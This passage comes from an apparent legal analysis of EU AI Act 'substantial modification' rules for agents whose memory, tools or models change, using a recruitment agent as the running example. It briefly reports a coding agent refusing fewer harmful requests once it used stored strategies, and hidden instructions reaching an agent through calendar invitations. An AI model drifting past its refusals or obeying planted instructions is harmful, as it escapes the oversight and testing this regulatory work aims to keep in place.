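The flowcharts for medical devices begin with an action by the manufacturer, but Article 3(23) refers to "a change" without specifying who or what makes it. The exception for learning systems supports a broad reading, because it would be unnecessary if a system's own adaptation could never count as a change.

Notes are closer to instructions than to the applications in the customer's database, because a note affects how the agent ranks people who apply later, while an application mainly affects the ranking it belongs to. This weakens any argument by the provider that notes are just data and, like new applications, don't require the system to be reassessed. A provider that rewrote the agent's instructions 4,000 times could hardly deny having changed the agent.

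It is less clear whether writing notes counts as *learning*. In a narrow technical sense, a system learns when training changes its weights, and the agent's weights stay fixed between releases. However, Recital 128 explains learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, which describes writing notes well. The CERRE paper also mentions performance changes that result from user interactions. If writing notes counts as learning, the provider can use the exception in Article 43(4), but it must also address feedback loops under Article 15.

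Gradual change creates a further difficulty. Suppose the agent at first ranks 7% of suitable applicants too low to be interviewed, the provider states in its documentation that this share will not exceed 10%, and each note raises the share by 0.001 percentage points. The agent reaches the limit with its 3,000th note, but that note raises the share no more than the first did. If the provider considers each note separately, it will never find a substantial modification.

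Schnurr discusses the same problem for small software updates. He suggests in the CERRE paper that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would create more work for providers. The idea suits notes even better than updates, because a provider can consider an update's effects when deciding to release it, whereas notes accumulate without any such decision.

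### The recruitment agent, change by change

Suppose the provider's documentation describes an agent that ranks applicants for office jobs, drafts reasons for the rankings and stores notes from recruiters' corrections. The documentation sets no limits on the notes, and the provider tested the agent only with an empty memory. The four changes from the first section would then be classified roughly as follows.

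| Change | Did the provider foresee it? | Effect on compliance or purpose | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 notes | It foresaw note-taking, but not the content or effect of the notes | Possibly on accuracy and on bias between groups; same purpose | Disputed |
| Calendar tool and interview booking | No | A new task, which the agent performs by acting on other systems | Probably |
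| Newer model | No | Probably on accuracy, for better or worse | Probably |
| Use for hiring nurses | No | Wider use within the same high-risk category | Unclear |

In a similar example from the CERRE paper, a retailer buys software that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then also uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The software now serves another use listed in Annex III, with data and functions that nobody tested.

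He then presents milder variants without deciding them. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, which resembles the step from office workers to nurses. It might retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications, with slightly different results for different demographic groups. It might also adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's configuration screen. This last variant most resembles the agent's notes, because the risks can change while the code and training data stay the same. But someone in the personnel department chooses the new weights and could test them first.

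In another variant, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. Schnurr says the result depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates or the exception for learning systems applies. The exception seems a poor fit, since a system has not learned anything when its provider replaces its model. A provider that expects to change models every few months would do better to describe these changes in the documentation in advance, including the tests each new model must pass.

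Even a trial of the new model can raise the question. Providers often send a random share of users to an updated version and compare the results. According to the CERRE paper, one could describe this as either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. If it is deployment, the provider of a high-risk system might have to complete a new assessment before the trial begins.

Notes are unlikely to change the agent's *intended purpose*, because the provider defines that purpose in documents the agent cannot rewrite. The dispute over memory is therefore about whether the notes affect compliance. The calendar tool raises a separate question of who is responsible, because the customer connected it.

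### What does a provider have to foresee?

A provider that designed memory into the agent from the start can argue that it foresaw every note, including the 4,000th, because it documented that the agent stores notes. It can add that nobody can predict what recruiters will write, and that if the law required this, no learning system could qualify for the exception meant for such systems.

Documenting that an agent will take notes is not enough to meet the exception in Article 43(4), which applies to predetermined changes to the system *and its performance*. That statement does not determine anything about performance, because it would cover both an agent that becomes excellent and one that starts rejecting everyone over 50. Recital 128 also requires the provider to have assessed the changes, and tests with an empty memory do not assess the effects of notes. The CERRE paper similarly reads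 the exception as requiring changes from learning to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, since changes beyond them could create new risks.

A court would probably read Article 3(23) together with the article that sets these conditions, though this remains untested. Article 3(23) uses the looser wording "foreseen or planned" and doesn't mention performance or documentation. If providers could rely on it alone, they could all avoid the detailed conditions for learning systems, which would then have little purpose.

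In the notation of the first section, the simple argument is that the provider has to foresee the update rule U. The stricter reading also requires a set S of memory states and a limit ε on the error within S, but it does not require the provider to predict individual notes.

If the simple argument succeeded, the provider would not have to repeat the conformity assessment, but the agent would still have to meet the Act's requirements. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. If the notes lead the agent to reject too many suitable applicants, it fails that requirement, whether or not the provider foresaw the notes.

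How broadly, then, may a provider foresee? The Act sets no maximum. Three possible entries in the agent's documentation show the range:

- *"The agent learns from recruiters' corrections."* This covers every possible note but predicts nothing that anyone could check.
- *"The agent stores up to 5,000 notes on job-related criteria. Within that limit, it ranks at most 10% of suitable applicants too low to be interviewed, and the rate differs by at most three percentage points between age groups."* The provider would need tests with many different memories to support this, and an authority could repeat them.
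- *"The agent stores notes only on required qualifications, for three named jobs, and deletes them after a month."* With a performance limit added, this would be much cheaper to test, but recruiters would have to teach the agent the same things again and again.

In the CERRE paper, Schnurr calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who bears the burden of later reassessments. A provider that defines the assessment broadly does more work before release but leaves less for later, when some of it might fall to customers who modify the system.

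The need for evidence should stop providers from claiming to have foreseen every change. In recruitment, however, no outsider checks that evidence before the product goes on sale. The FDA can reject a change control plan that is too vague, whereas a European provider of recruitment software decides for itself whether its plan is too broad. If a market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) disagrees, it will probably do so only after a complaint or an incident, when the agent has already ranked thousands of people.

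### Anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

Nannini and colleagues divide changes in an agent's behaviour during use into anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift. Under the articles discussed above, adaptation that the provider anticipated is not a substantial modification, and neither is continued learning that meets the conditions of Article 43(4). Unforeseen drift is a substantial modification as soon as it affects compliance.

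The recruitment agent could show all of these. When it gives more credit for night shifts because a recruiter told it to, that is intended adaptation. If the provider also let the model retrain itself every month on recruiters' decisions, that would be continued learning. If hundreds of reasonable notes about "recent experience" together made the agent rank older applicants lower, that would be emergent drift. Intended adaptation and harmful drift can therefore come from the same notes, and a provider may not notice the difference by reading each note separately.

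Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with *untraceable* drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The argument that memory is "foreseen" does not refute this. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including those relevant for identifying situations that may result in a substantial modification. A provider that cannot tell from its logs whether an agent's behaviour is drifting therefore has a problem under Article 12, even if the drift turns out to be harmless or foreseen.

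This conclusion does not rule out agents with memory. A provider could record every note the agent writes, when it wrote the note, and which notes it consulted for each ranking. Many current products keep no such record and would need to add one, which is ordinary engineering work.

It is debatable how much a provider must be able to trace. Article 12 requires logs of relevant events, but a provider with complete logs might still be unable to work out which of 4,000 notes lowered older applicants' scores. The provider would probably meet the logging requirement but would have to correct the agent anyway, perhaps by deleting more notes than necessary.

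Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. If the agent gains tools in service, the provider would have to keep this inventory up to date, since a list made at release would not include a calendar connected later.

### Schnurr's proposed criteria

The Act does not specify how much a change must affect compliance to count as a substantial modification. In the CERRE paper, Schnurr proposes that official guidance should treat compliance as likely to be affected when new functions create new or greater risks, when performance against functional requirements changes significantly, or when properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability change significantly. Where feasible, regulators could add numerical thresholds.

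These criteria work well for memory because two of them depend on changes in the system's behaviour, whatever their cause. The 39-point rise in errors when users were mistaken, described earlier, would be significant by any reasonable threshold. The 1.5-point rise in the simulated bank might not be, unless the errors mainly affected one group of people.

To apply the criteria, though, the provider has to measure the effect. It can only find out whether 4,000 notes have made the agent less accurate by testing the agent with those notes, and that test is already a large part of the reassessment the provider may be hoping to avoid. With a numerical threshold, the provider would know how to judge the result but still not when to run the test.

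Schnurr also sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the system around it, the safeguards or the organisation, for example in who oversees the system. His examples at the system level include new tools, additional data sources and revised instructions that unlock new capabilities. He does not list accumulated memory, although it would fit there. He recommends that the guidance give examples of changes that do and do not count, as the Medical Device Coordination Group did for device software.

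Schnurr's general advice is to keep routine changes outside the rules on substantial modification, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though the views are his own. The advice is sensible for updates that a provider tests before release, but it is harder to accept for notes, which can take effect before anyone has tested them.

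### Systems already on the market

The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026. Article 111(2), which the European Parliament and Council reworded in 2026, covers systems released before the relevant date. The Act applies to their providers and deployers only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on.

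According to a recital in the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline may go on selling others of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. After a significant design change, the provider must comply in full, which includes a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

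Suppose the provider first sells the recruitment agent to private employers in November 2027. If it later replaces the model, it has probably changed the design significantly. Storing more notes can be read as leaving the design unchanged, because the design includes the *mechanism* for taking notes, which stays the same however many notes the agent stores. On that reading, the agent could adapt to its recruiters for ten years without coming under the rules for high-risk systems.

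This gives providers a reason to release adaptive products before the deadline and then avoid changing the code. Makers of older medical devices have a similar incentive under the transitional rules of device law. But a device with fixed software stays roughly as it was, while an agent with memory can change a great deal without any legal change to its design. A court might decide that an agent's accumulated notes amounted to a redesign, but the Act's wording offers little support for that.

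### Guidelines and standards

The Commission lists guidelines on substantial modification among its planned guidance in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have published them. It released draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. This draft covers only which systems count as high-risk, according to the lawyers Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. Nannini and colleagues found that the Commission's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents by early 2026, and that its help desk called its own thinking on them "only preliminary".

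Guidance on post-market monitoring is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment software take effect. Every provider of a high-risk system must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for the plan, but the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template so that providers could adapt monitoring to their organisations. A provider will therefore have some freedom to decide whether its plan includes testing the agent with its accumulated memory.

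The only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286, the quality management standard mentioned in the first section. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard to support the Act. It has had official status since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard helps providers comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

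An earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has a clause on changes to AI systems and repeats the Act's definition of substantial modification, but refers to compliance with all applicable regulatory requirements instead of only those in one section of the Act, such as accuracy and human oversight. A provider that followed the draft literally would therefore treat more changes as substantial, although a standard cannot alter the legal definition.

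### Medical devices under two laws

Many AI medical devices will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act from August 2028. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, but left medical devices where they were. The assessment under device law must also cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers can disregard parts of the AI Act because product law already protects people equally well or better.

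A manufacturer that updates such a device may therefore have to apply both the device rules on changes and Article 3(23). The AI Act's test covers any unforeseen change to the system that affects compliance, while the flowchart for older devices starts with a change to the software's design or purpose. The lung program that writes notes from radiologists' corrections is thus more likely to fall under the AI Act's test.

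Notified bodies will need suitable expertise to assess such products. The amended Act has a new Annex XIV, whose codes define the kinds of system each body may assess. One code covers systems that "learn from their environment", but it belongs to a group that excludes generative AI. Generative systems have their own code, and agentic AI is named under emerging technologies not covered elsewhere. For a lung agent built on a language model, a notified body might need the code for generative AI, the one for agentic AI, or both. The codes do not affect when a manufacturer must repeat an assessment. Recruitment systems have no code, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that have them.

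Problems can arise even when every device maker follows its change control plan. In an example from the CERRE paper, a hospital uses AI systems from four vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. System D helps allocate beds, based partly on System C's results. The vendor of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate.

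Judged alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors validated their systems with the old scores. If System A now places some patients in a lower risk class, System C will apply looser alarm limits to them and may react too late when they deteriorate. System C's weights and settings have not changed, only its inputs, from P₀ to P₁. Its vendor has no modification of its own to assess and may not know about the update.

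## Who must act when a customer, user or supplier makes the change?

The vendor of the hospital's alarm system may never hear about the update that makes its alarms unreliable. The recruitment provider has a similar problem, because its customer connected the calendar tool, recruiters supplied the reasons behind the 4,000 notes, and another company trains the model. Article 25 of the EU AI Act determines when one of these outsiders takes over the provider's duties.

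### How a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), as given by Osborne Clarke, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- (a) It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- (b) It makes a substantial modification (an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose) to a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
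- (c) It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The new provider takes on all of a provider's obligations, including conformity assessment, technical documentation, a quality management system and post-market monitoring. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it remains the provider of the copies it sells to other customers.

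The original provider must still help the new one. Under the July 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026), this help can include documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. An original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption suits the maker of a general-purpose assistant, but it is unlikely to help the recruitment provider, whose agent was high-risk from the start.

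Only rule (a) allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently. Under (b) and (c), the parties can agree on who does the work and who pays for it, but the wording does not let them choose who the provider is.

### Modifying a system and repurposing one

Under rule (c), unlike rule (b), there is no assessed system to compare the changed one with, because an ordinary chatbot does not need a conformity assessment. Rule (c) can also apply without any technical change. In an example from the CERRE paper, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool that sends it CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the chat system has not changed.

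In the paper's next, harder example, a company gives the same assistant to all its employees. The personnel department uses it to summarise CVs and compare candidates' degrees, but still ranks the candidates by hand. If this were enough for rule (c) to apply, many employers would become providers without knowing it.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would move much of this burden to the supplier. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A supplier that failed this test would already be the provider of a high-risk system, so rule (c) would not apply to its customer, because it covers only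 systems that were not already high-risk.

Agents can also move into a high-risk use by themselves. An office agent told to "fill the vacancy in accounts" might open the applications folder and start ranking applicants, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines extend to agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. That helps classify the agent but doesn't identify who changed its purpose, and rule (c) is poorly suited to such cases, according to the CERRE paper.

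### Four people who can change the recruitment agent

| Change | Who can see it | Who can test it | Who is legally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer connects a tool or loads company data | The customer; the provider only if it hosts the agent or hears from the customer | The provider has the tests, the customer has the data | The provider if its assessment covered the change; otherwise probably the customer, as new provider |
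| Recruiters' corrections fill the memory | Each recruiter sees a few corrections; the customer and provider see the notes if the software shows them | Mainly the provider, using a copy of the notes | Usually the provider; the customer must monitor the agent |
| The model supplier replaces the model | The supplier; the provider if it receives notice | The supplier can test the model, the provider the whole agent | The provider for the agent, the supplier for the model |
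| A tool supplier changes its service | Often only the supplier | The provider or customer, once either notices | Whoever is the provider of the agent |

If the provider had offered calendar connections as a setting and assessed the agent with them, the customer who connected a calendar would simply be using the product. In the example, the provider did not foresee the tool, so the customer has probably become the provider of an agent that it did not build. The same would apply to the retailer in the previous section, which added staff records and video analysis to its recruitment software. The CERRE paper finds no duty for either company to report the change to the original provider merely because it made one. A deployer that loads its own data must ensure, to the extent that it controls the input, that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

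The recruiters' notes are different because it is hard to say who made the modification. Recruiters supply the reasons, but the agent turns them into notes under a rule the provider designed. The recruiter is not a separate party, since the deployer is the organisation under whose authority staff use the system. The original provider therefore most likely remains responsible, and it has to decide whether the notes require a new assessment. A customer that deliberately used the memory to teach the agent a new job, such as assessing staff for promotion, would find it much harder to argue that the provider was still responsible.

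The customer still has duties under Article 26. It must monitor the agent "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the instructions don't mention memory, the customer has little guidance on how to monitor it. The customer must also keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months. If a correction in January produces a bad note and somebody notices the effect in September, a customer that kept logs for only six months would already have deleted the record of that correction.

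It is fairly simple to decide who must act when the provider chooses when to replace the model, as in our example, because the provider makes the change itself. It is harder when a supplier updates the model behind an unchanged name or withdraws the old version. Read literally, rule (b) might even make the supplier the provider of the recruitment agent, since it applies to any third party that makes a substantial modification. A supplier with thousands of business customers would then become the provider of many high-risk systems whenever it released an update, which legislators almost certainly did not want.

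Lawmakers chose a milder duty. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation obligations to makers of general-purpose models. The final Article 25(4) requires the provider and supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, access and other help that the provider needs to comply. AI models are among the supplies it covers. A cloud platform often stands between the two companies. CERRE (2025) calls such platforms influential intermediaries that the Act barely considers, although they could be pivotal for sharing information.

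Tool suppliers are the hardest to involve. If a search service changes how it orders results, an agent that uses it may find different facts about an applicant the next day. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the operator of a web service may not know that a high-risk system uses it, because the agent connects only while it is running. The Act exempts tools under a free and open-source licence from the written agreement, but a web service that is free of charge usually has no such licence. The provider of the agent remains responsible for accuracy in any case.

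### The one-third rule for modified models

A company can also become the provider of a *model* by modifying it. The CERRE paper cites the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, under which this happens when the modification significantly changes a general-purpose model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the guidelines use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The modifier counts as the provider if

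C_mod > C₀ / 3,

where C₀ is the compute used to train the original model and C_mod is the compute used to modify it.

Very little that a recruitment company does would come close to the threshold. Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Retraining the model on 100 million tokens of old applications would therefore take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/55,000 of the threshold.

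Adding stored notes or new tools requires no training, so C_mod is zero however much the agent's behaviour changes. Changes to permissions don't reach the threshold either. The coding agent described earlier refused far fewer harmful requests when it used its stored strategies, although nobody had retrained the model.

The rule is reasonable for its purpose, which is to identify companies that have in effect made a new model. A customer that connects a calendar has not done that, and it would make little sense to ask it for the documentation expected of a model developer. The compute figure misleads only if someone takes it as evidence that a *system* is unchanged. CERRE argues that agentic AI shifts much of the relevant risk to deployment choices, and a count of training operations includes none of them. Article 25(1) does apply to such choices and has no compute threshold.

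### Four systems in one hospital

The CERRE paper's hospital example, introduced in the previous section, is difficult because every company may have followed the rules. Each of the four systems passed its own conformity assessment before the hospital linked them through its clinical information system. System A scores each patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. If the score is high, System B doses the anaesthetic more cautiously and System C sets tight alarm limits on the ward. For other patients, System C uses looser limits so that staff do not tire of false alarms. System C also estimates how likely each patient is to deteriorate, and System D uses that estimate to plan beds and discharges.

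System A's permitted update makes its scores for elderly patients more accurate, but it can still do harm. Suppose the high-risk class begins at 10%. The old version put an 80-year-old woman's risk at 12%, and the new one puts it at 8%, which is closer to the truth. She moves to the lower class and gets the looser alarm limits. But System C's vendor validated those limits when the lower class consisted mostly of younger patients, who can safely tolerate a larger fall in blood pressure. System C now raises the alarm late, and until then it reports a low probability of deterioration, so System D may suggest sending her home early. System B has also been less cautious with her anaesthetic.

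Possibly none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification. The vendor of System A foresaw its change, so the change does not meet the first condition of the definition. Systems B, C and D have the same weights, settings and purpose as before. The combination has changed, but nobody assessed it, so there is no baseline for comparison. One could argue that by linking the four, the hospital put a new, composite AI system into service for its own use and became its provider. Few hospitals could carry out the assessment this would require. The CERRE paper does not settle who is responsible and asks for guidance.

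The knowledge needed to prevent the harm is also divided. System A's vendor knows about the update, the hospital knows which systems use the scores, and System C's vendor knows which scores it tested. Article 72 requires providers to monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which gives System C's vendor a reason to ask the hospital where its inputs come from. The hospital is best placed to tell the other vendors about the update, since it receives the update and has the list of connections. It could ask for System A to produce both the old and new scores for a few weeks, and have the other vendors check the patients who change class before it switches over.

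### Where should the burden lie?

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article on how the Act divides duties, builds on four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For the recruitment agent, these do not all point to the same company. Both companies benefit, but the customer controls which tools the agent has and which corrections it receives. The provider can better foresee how a growing memory affects an agent, and it has the engineers and test cases.

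Making the provider responsible for testing costs less, because it can develop one test for large memories and use it for 500 customers who would otherwise each have to develop their own. It also gives the provider a reason to design a memory that is easy to inspect. Gardhouse and colleagues mention that software companies in the United States shifted risk management to their users, and warn that this can undermine safety when those responsible lack practical control.

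The argument for making deployers act is that providers cannot test for settings they have never seen. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a provider may learn little from testing an agent on friendly users. If providers had to answer for everything customers do, they would probably also forbid most tools and memories, including useful ones.

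I find no single owner convincing for the whole burden.

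## What events should trigger a new evaluation?

Whichever company carries the burden, someone there has to decide when to test again. A *re-evaluation trigger* is an event, measurement or date that obliges someone to repeat all or part of an assessment. Existing rules use five kinds:

- A named change, such as a new model or a new tool. This catches deliberate decisions, but it misses changes that nobody listed or decided on.
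- A measured threshold, such as a two-point rise in errors. This catches a change whatever its cause, but only in the quantity that somebody measures.
- An incident. This catches failures that no tester imagined, though usually after someone has suffered harm.
- A date. This catches slow accumulation, but anything that goes wrong the day after a test goes unnoticed until the next one.
- A gain in capability. This catches a system that can do dangerous new things, but not one that has merely become careless.

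In the recruitment example, the provider could easily list the calendar tool and the newer model in advance as triggers for a new evaluation. The 4,000 notes are harder to anticipate because nobody decided to add them as a group, so only a scheduled date or a measurement would reliably prompt the provider to test their effect.

### Vehicles: does the old test still cover the car?

Car makers now send new software to cars already on the road. Each model's *type-approval*, the official confirmation that it meets the rules, is based on tests of a vehicle with the older software. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for such updates, and the European Union has added it to the requirements for approving whole vehicles.

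*UN Regulation No. 156*, as reproduced by Glama, requires the manufacturer to determine before each update whether it affects any approved system, and whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were missing or switched off at approval. The manufacturer must also consider whether the approval documents need changing, whether the changed functions affect the approval, and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". This last criterion is very close to the idea of an assessed range. It concerns the evidence, whereas most of the rules in earlier sections concern the size or purpose of the change.

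If a modification affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documents, the manufacturer notifies the approval authority. The authority can accept that the vehicle still complies or demand a further test report. The manufacturer also needs a process for identifying which other systems depend on the updated one. The hospital in the previous section had no such process for its four AI systems, but a car has one manufacturer responsible for the whole vehicle.

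The Regulation also provides a way to check which software a car is running. A manufacturer can give the software behind each approval an identification number, which it must change if an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. Amendments to the Regulation revise the rules on these numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal in *UN R156* (2025). The amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 (United Nations, 2026). An equivalent number for the recruitment agent would have to cover its memory as well as its code, so it would change with every new note.

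Accumulated memory would not trigger the Regulation's checks, because they start with a "software update", meaning a package that upgrades software to a new version. The Regulation's definition of software includes data, unlike the FDA's, but a car that gradually learned its driver's habits would have received no package. If the manufacturer collected what its cars had learned and sent it back to them once a month, each delivery would probably count as an update. So would the weekly batches of notes proposed earlier for the lung agent.

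### Aircraft: learned and learning systems

Aviation regulators distinguish AI that finishes learning before approval from AI that keeps learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls these "learned" and "learning" AI in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. Its European counterpart, EASA, limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to systems that learn offline, before they enter service, and left online learning for later.

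The ordinary rules on design changes can determine when a learned system needs a new evaluation. Under US aviation rules, a change to an approved design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Retraining a runway-detection model, for example, produces a new version that the manufacturer can classify and test before any aircraft flies with it.

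A learning system never reaches a point at which its design is finished. Excluding learning systems is reasonable for aircraft, where a mistake can kill hundreds of people and airlines can manage without software that adapts in flight. It would be much less attractive for recruitment software, whose buyers want it to adapt.

An agent with fixed weights and a growing memory doesn't fit well under either "learned" or "learning". Its model is learned, since training ended before release, but its behaviour keeps changing as if it were still learning. A manufacturer could describe a maintenance assistant as learned, and this would be true of the model even if mechanics had been adding corrections to the assistant's memory for a year. For the distinction to be useful, an aviation authority would have to apply it to the whole system, including its memory.

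### Connected products: does the update add a new risk?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from baby monitors to business software. Its definition of substantial modification mirrors the AI Act's, as CERRE notes, but concerns compliance with these requirements.

Under the Commission's draft guidance, which CERRE discusses, an update is substantial if it brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The manufacturer checks whether the update introduces new threat vectors (routes an attacker can use to get in), enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks already identified. The final guidance came out on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, it covers substantial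 modification and contains 67 practical examples. The guidance is not binding, and the Act's main obligations apply only from 11 December 2027.

The draft's factors sort the changes to the recruitment agent quite well. The calendar tool gives anyone who can send an invitation a new way to put text in front of the agent. If the provider never considered this, the change looks substantial. A newer model might resist hidden instructions better or worse than the old one, so the provider would have to test it.

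Ordinary notes open no new route of attack, since recruiters could already write to the memory on the first day, but they could still change the impact of an attack. A planted instruction can do limited harm in an agent with an empty memory, but it might expose the details of thousands of applicants if the agent has stored them. A careful manufacturer would estimate this impact at the start, for the largest memory it allows. CERRE points out that the Act concerns only cybersecurity, so its value for the AI Act lies in its method. These tests would not detect, for example, a memory that makes an agent unfair to older applicants.

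### Banks: measuring the effect of a change

Banking has the most precise thresholds. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its *risk-weighted exposures*, which are roughly its loans weighted by how risky they are. A bank may use its own models to calculate the weights if its supervisor gives permission. Lower weights reduce the capital it must hold, so the bank has a financial interest in changes to the models that make its loans look safer.

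The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to banks' risk models into three tiers. A bank needs approval for a change that lowers the whole group's risk-weighted exposures by at least 1.5%, or those the model covers by at least 15%. If the change lowers the model's exposures by at least 5%, the bank must notify the supervisor two months in advance. It reports other changes afterwards, at least once a year. The regulation also lists specific changes that can fall into a higher tier regardless of their measured effect, and a bank that is unsure must choose the highest tier that might apply.

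Suppose a group has €100 billion in risk-weighted exposures, and a mortgage model covers €8 billion of them. The bank recalibrates the model, and the €8 billion falls to €7.2 billion. That is a 10% fall for the model but only 0.8% for the group, so the bank gives two months' notice. To measure the effect, it must compare the old and new models on the same loans at the same point in time, much as the memory experiments described earlier used the same tasks throughout.

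These thresholds count only falls in the total, so they can miss large changes in individual results, which matters for AI. If a new model moved half the customers up a grade and the other half down, the bank's capital might hardly change, though many people would pay a different price for a loan.

The European Banking Authority drafts such rules for the Commission. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (March 2026) would require approval for any change that fundamentally alters the ranking of customers or their distribution across grades. The bank would decide how to measure this and set the limit. A similar rule would suit the recruitment agent, which ranks applicants. The provider could keep 500 old applications, have the agent rank them with and without its notes, and count how many applicants move into or out of the group that gets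 an interview.

The draft also says that new data about the loans a model rates is not a change to the model, but recalibrating the model is, even if the bank does so only because the underlying data have been updated. For the recruitment agent, a new application would be data to be rated, while a note in the agent's memory would be closer to recalibration. Months of accumulated notes would then count as a change that the provider would have to measure. The analogy is imperfect because a bank decides when to recalibrate, while the agent writes its notes without being asked.

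Changes to the tests should count as triggers too. Under the draft, a bank must give notice before it removes a validation test or lowers a pass mark, but it may report a stricter test after introducing it. AI providers revise their test suites constantly, and few of the rules discussed so far would require a new evaluation when a provider quietly drops a test its agent keeps failing.

### Incidents

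A serious incident shows that something was wrong with the assessment, the system or the way people used it. Most laws first require a report of the incident and lead to a new evaluation only indirectly. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026.

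Under Article 73, the provider may not, before informing the authorities, investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is awkward for systems with memory, because an agent that keeps taking notes alters itself. If recruiters keep using the agent for two weeks after an incident, it may add several hundred notes to the one that caused the problem, and rewrite or delete others. The provider would be wise to save a copy of the memory as soon as it hears of the incident, along with the model version, the instructions and the tool list.

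Incidents are a poor trigger for a new evaluation when the harm, unlike a car crash, looks like normal operation. An applicant whom the agent ranked 40th instead of fifth gets a polite rejection and has no reason to suspect the software, so a provider that waited for complaints would learn about biased rankings long after it learned about leaked passwords. The AI Act counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, including unlawful discrimination, but somebody has to compare many rankings to find it.

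### Dates

Scheduled tests are the simplest protection against changes in behaviour caused by accumulated memory, because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change. Many certificates already expire, including those from notified bodies. A car maker's certificate for its update processes lasts at most three years, but its vehicles' type-approvals remain valid after that certificate expires. Renewal therefore involves checking the manufacturer's procedures and need not involve retesting any cars.

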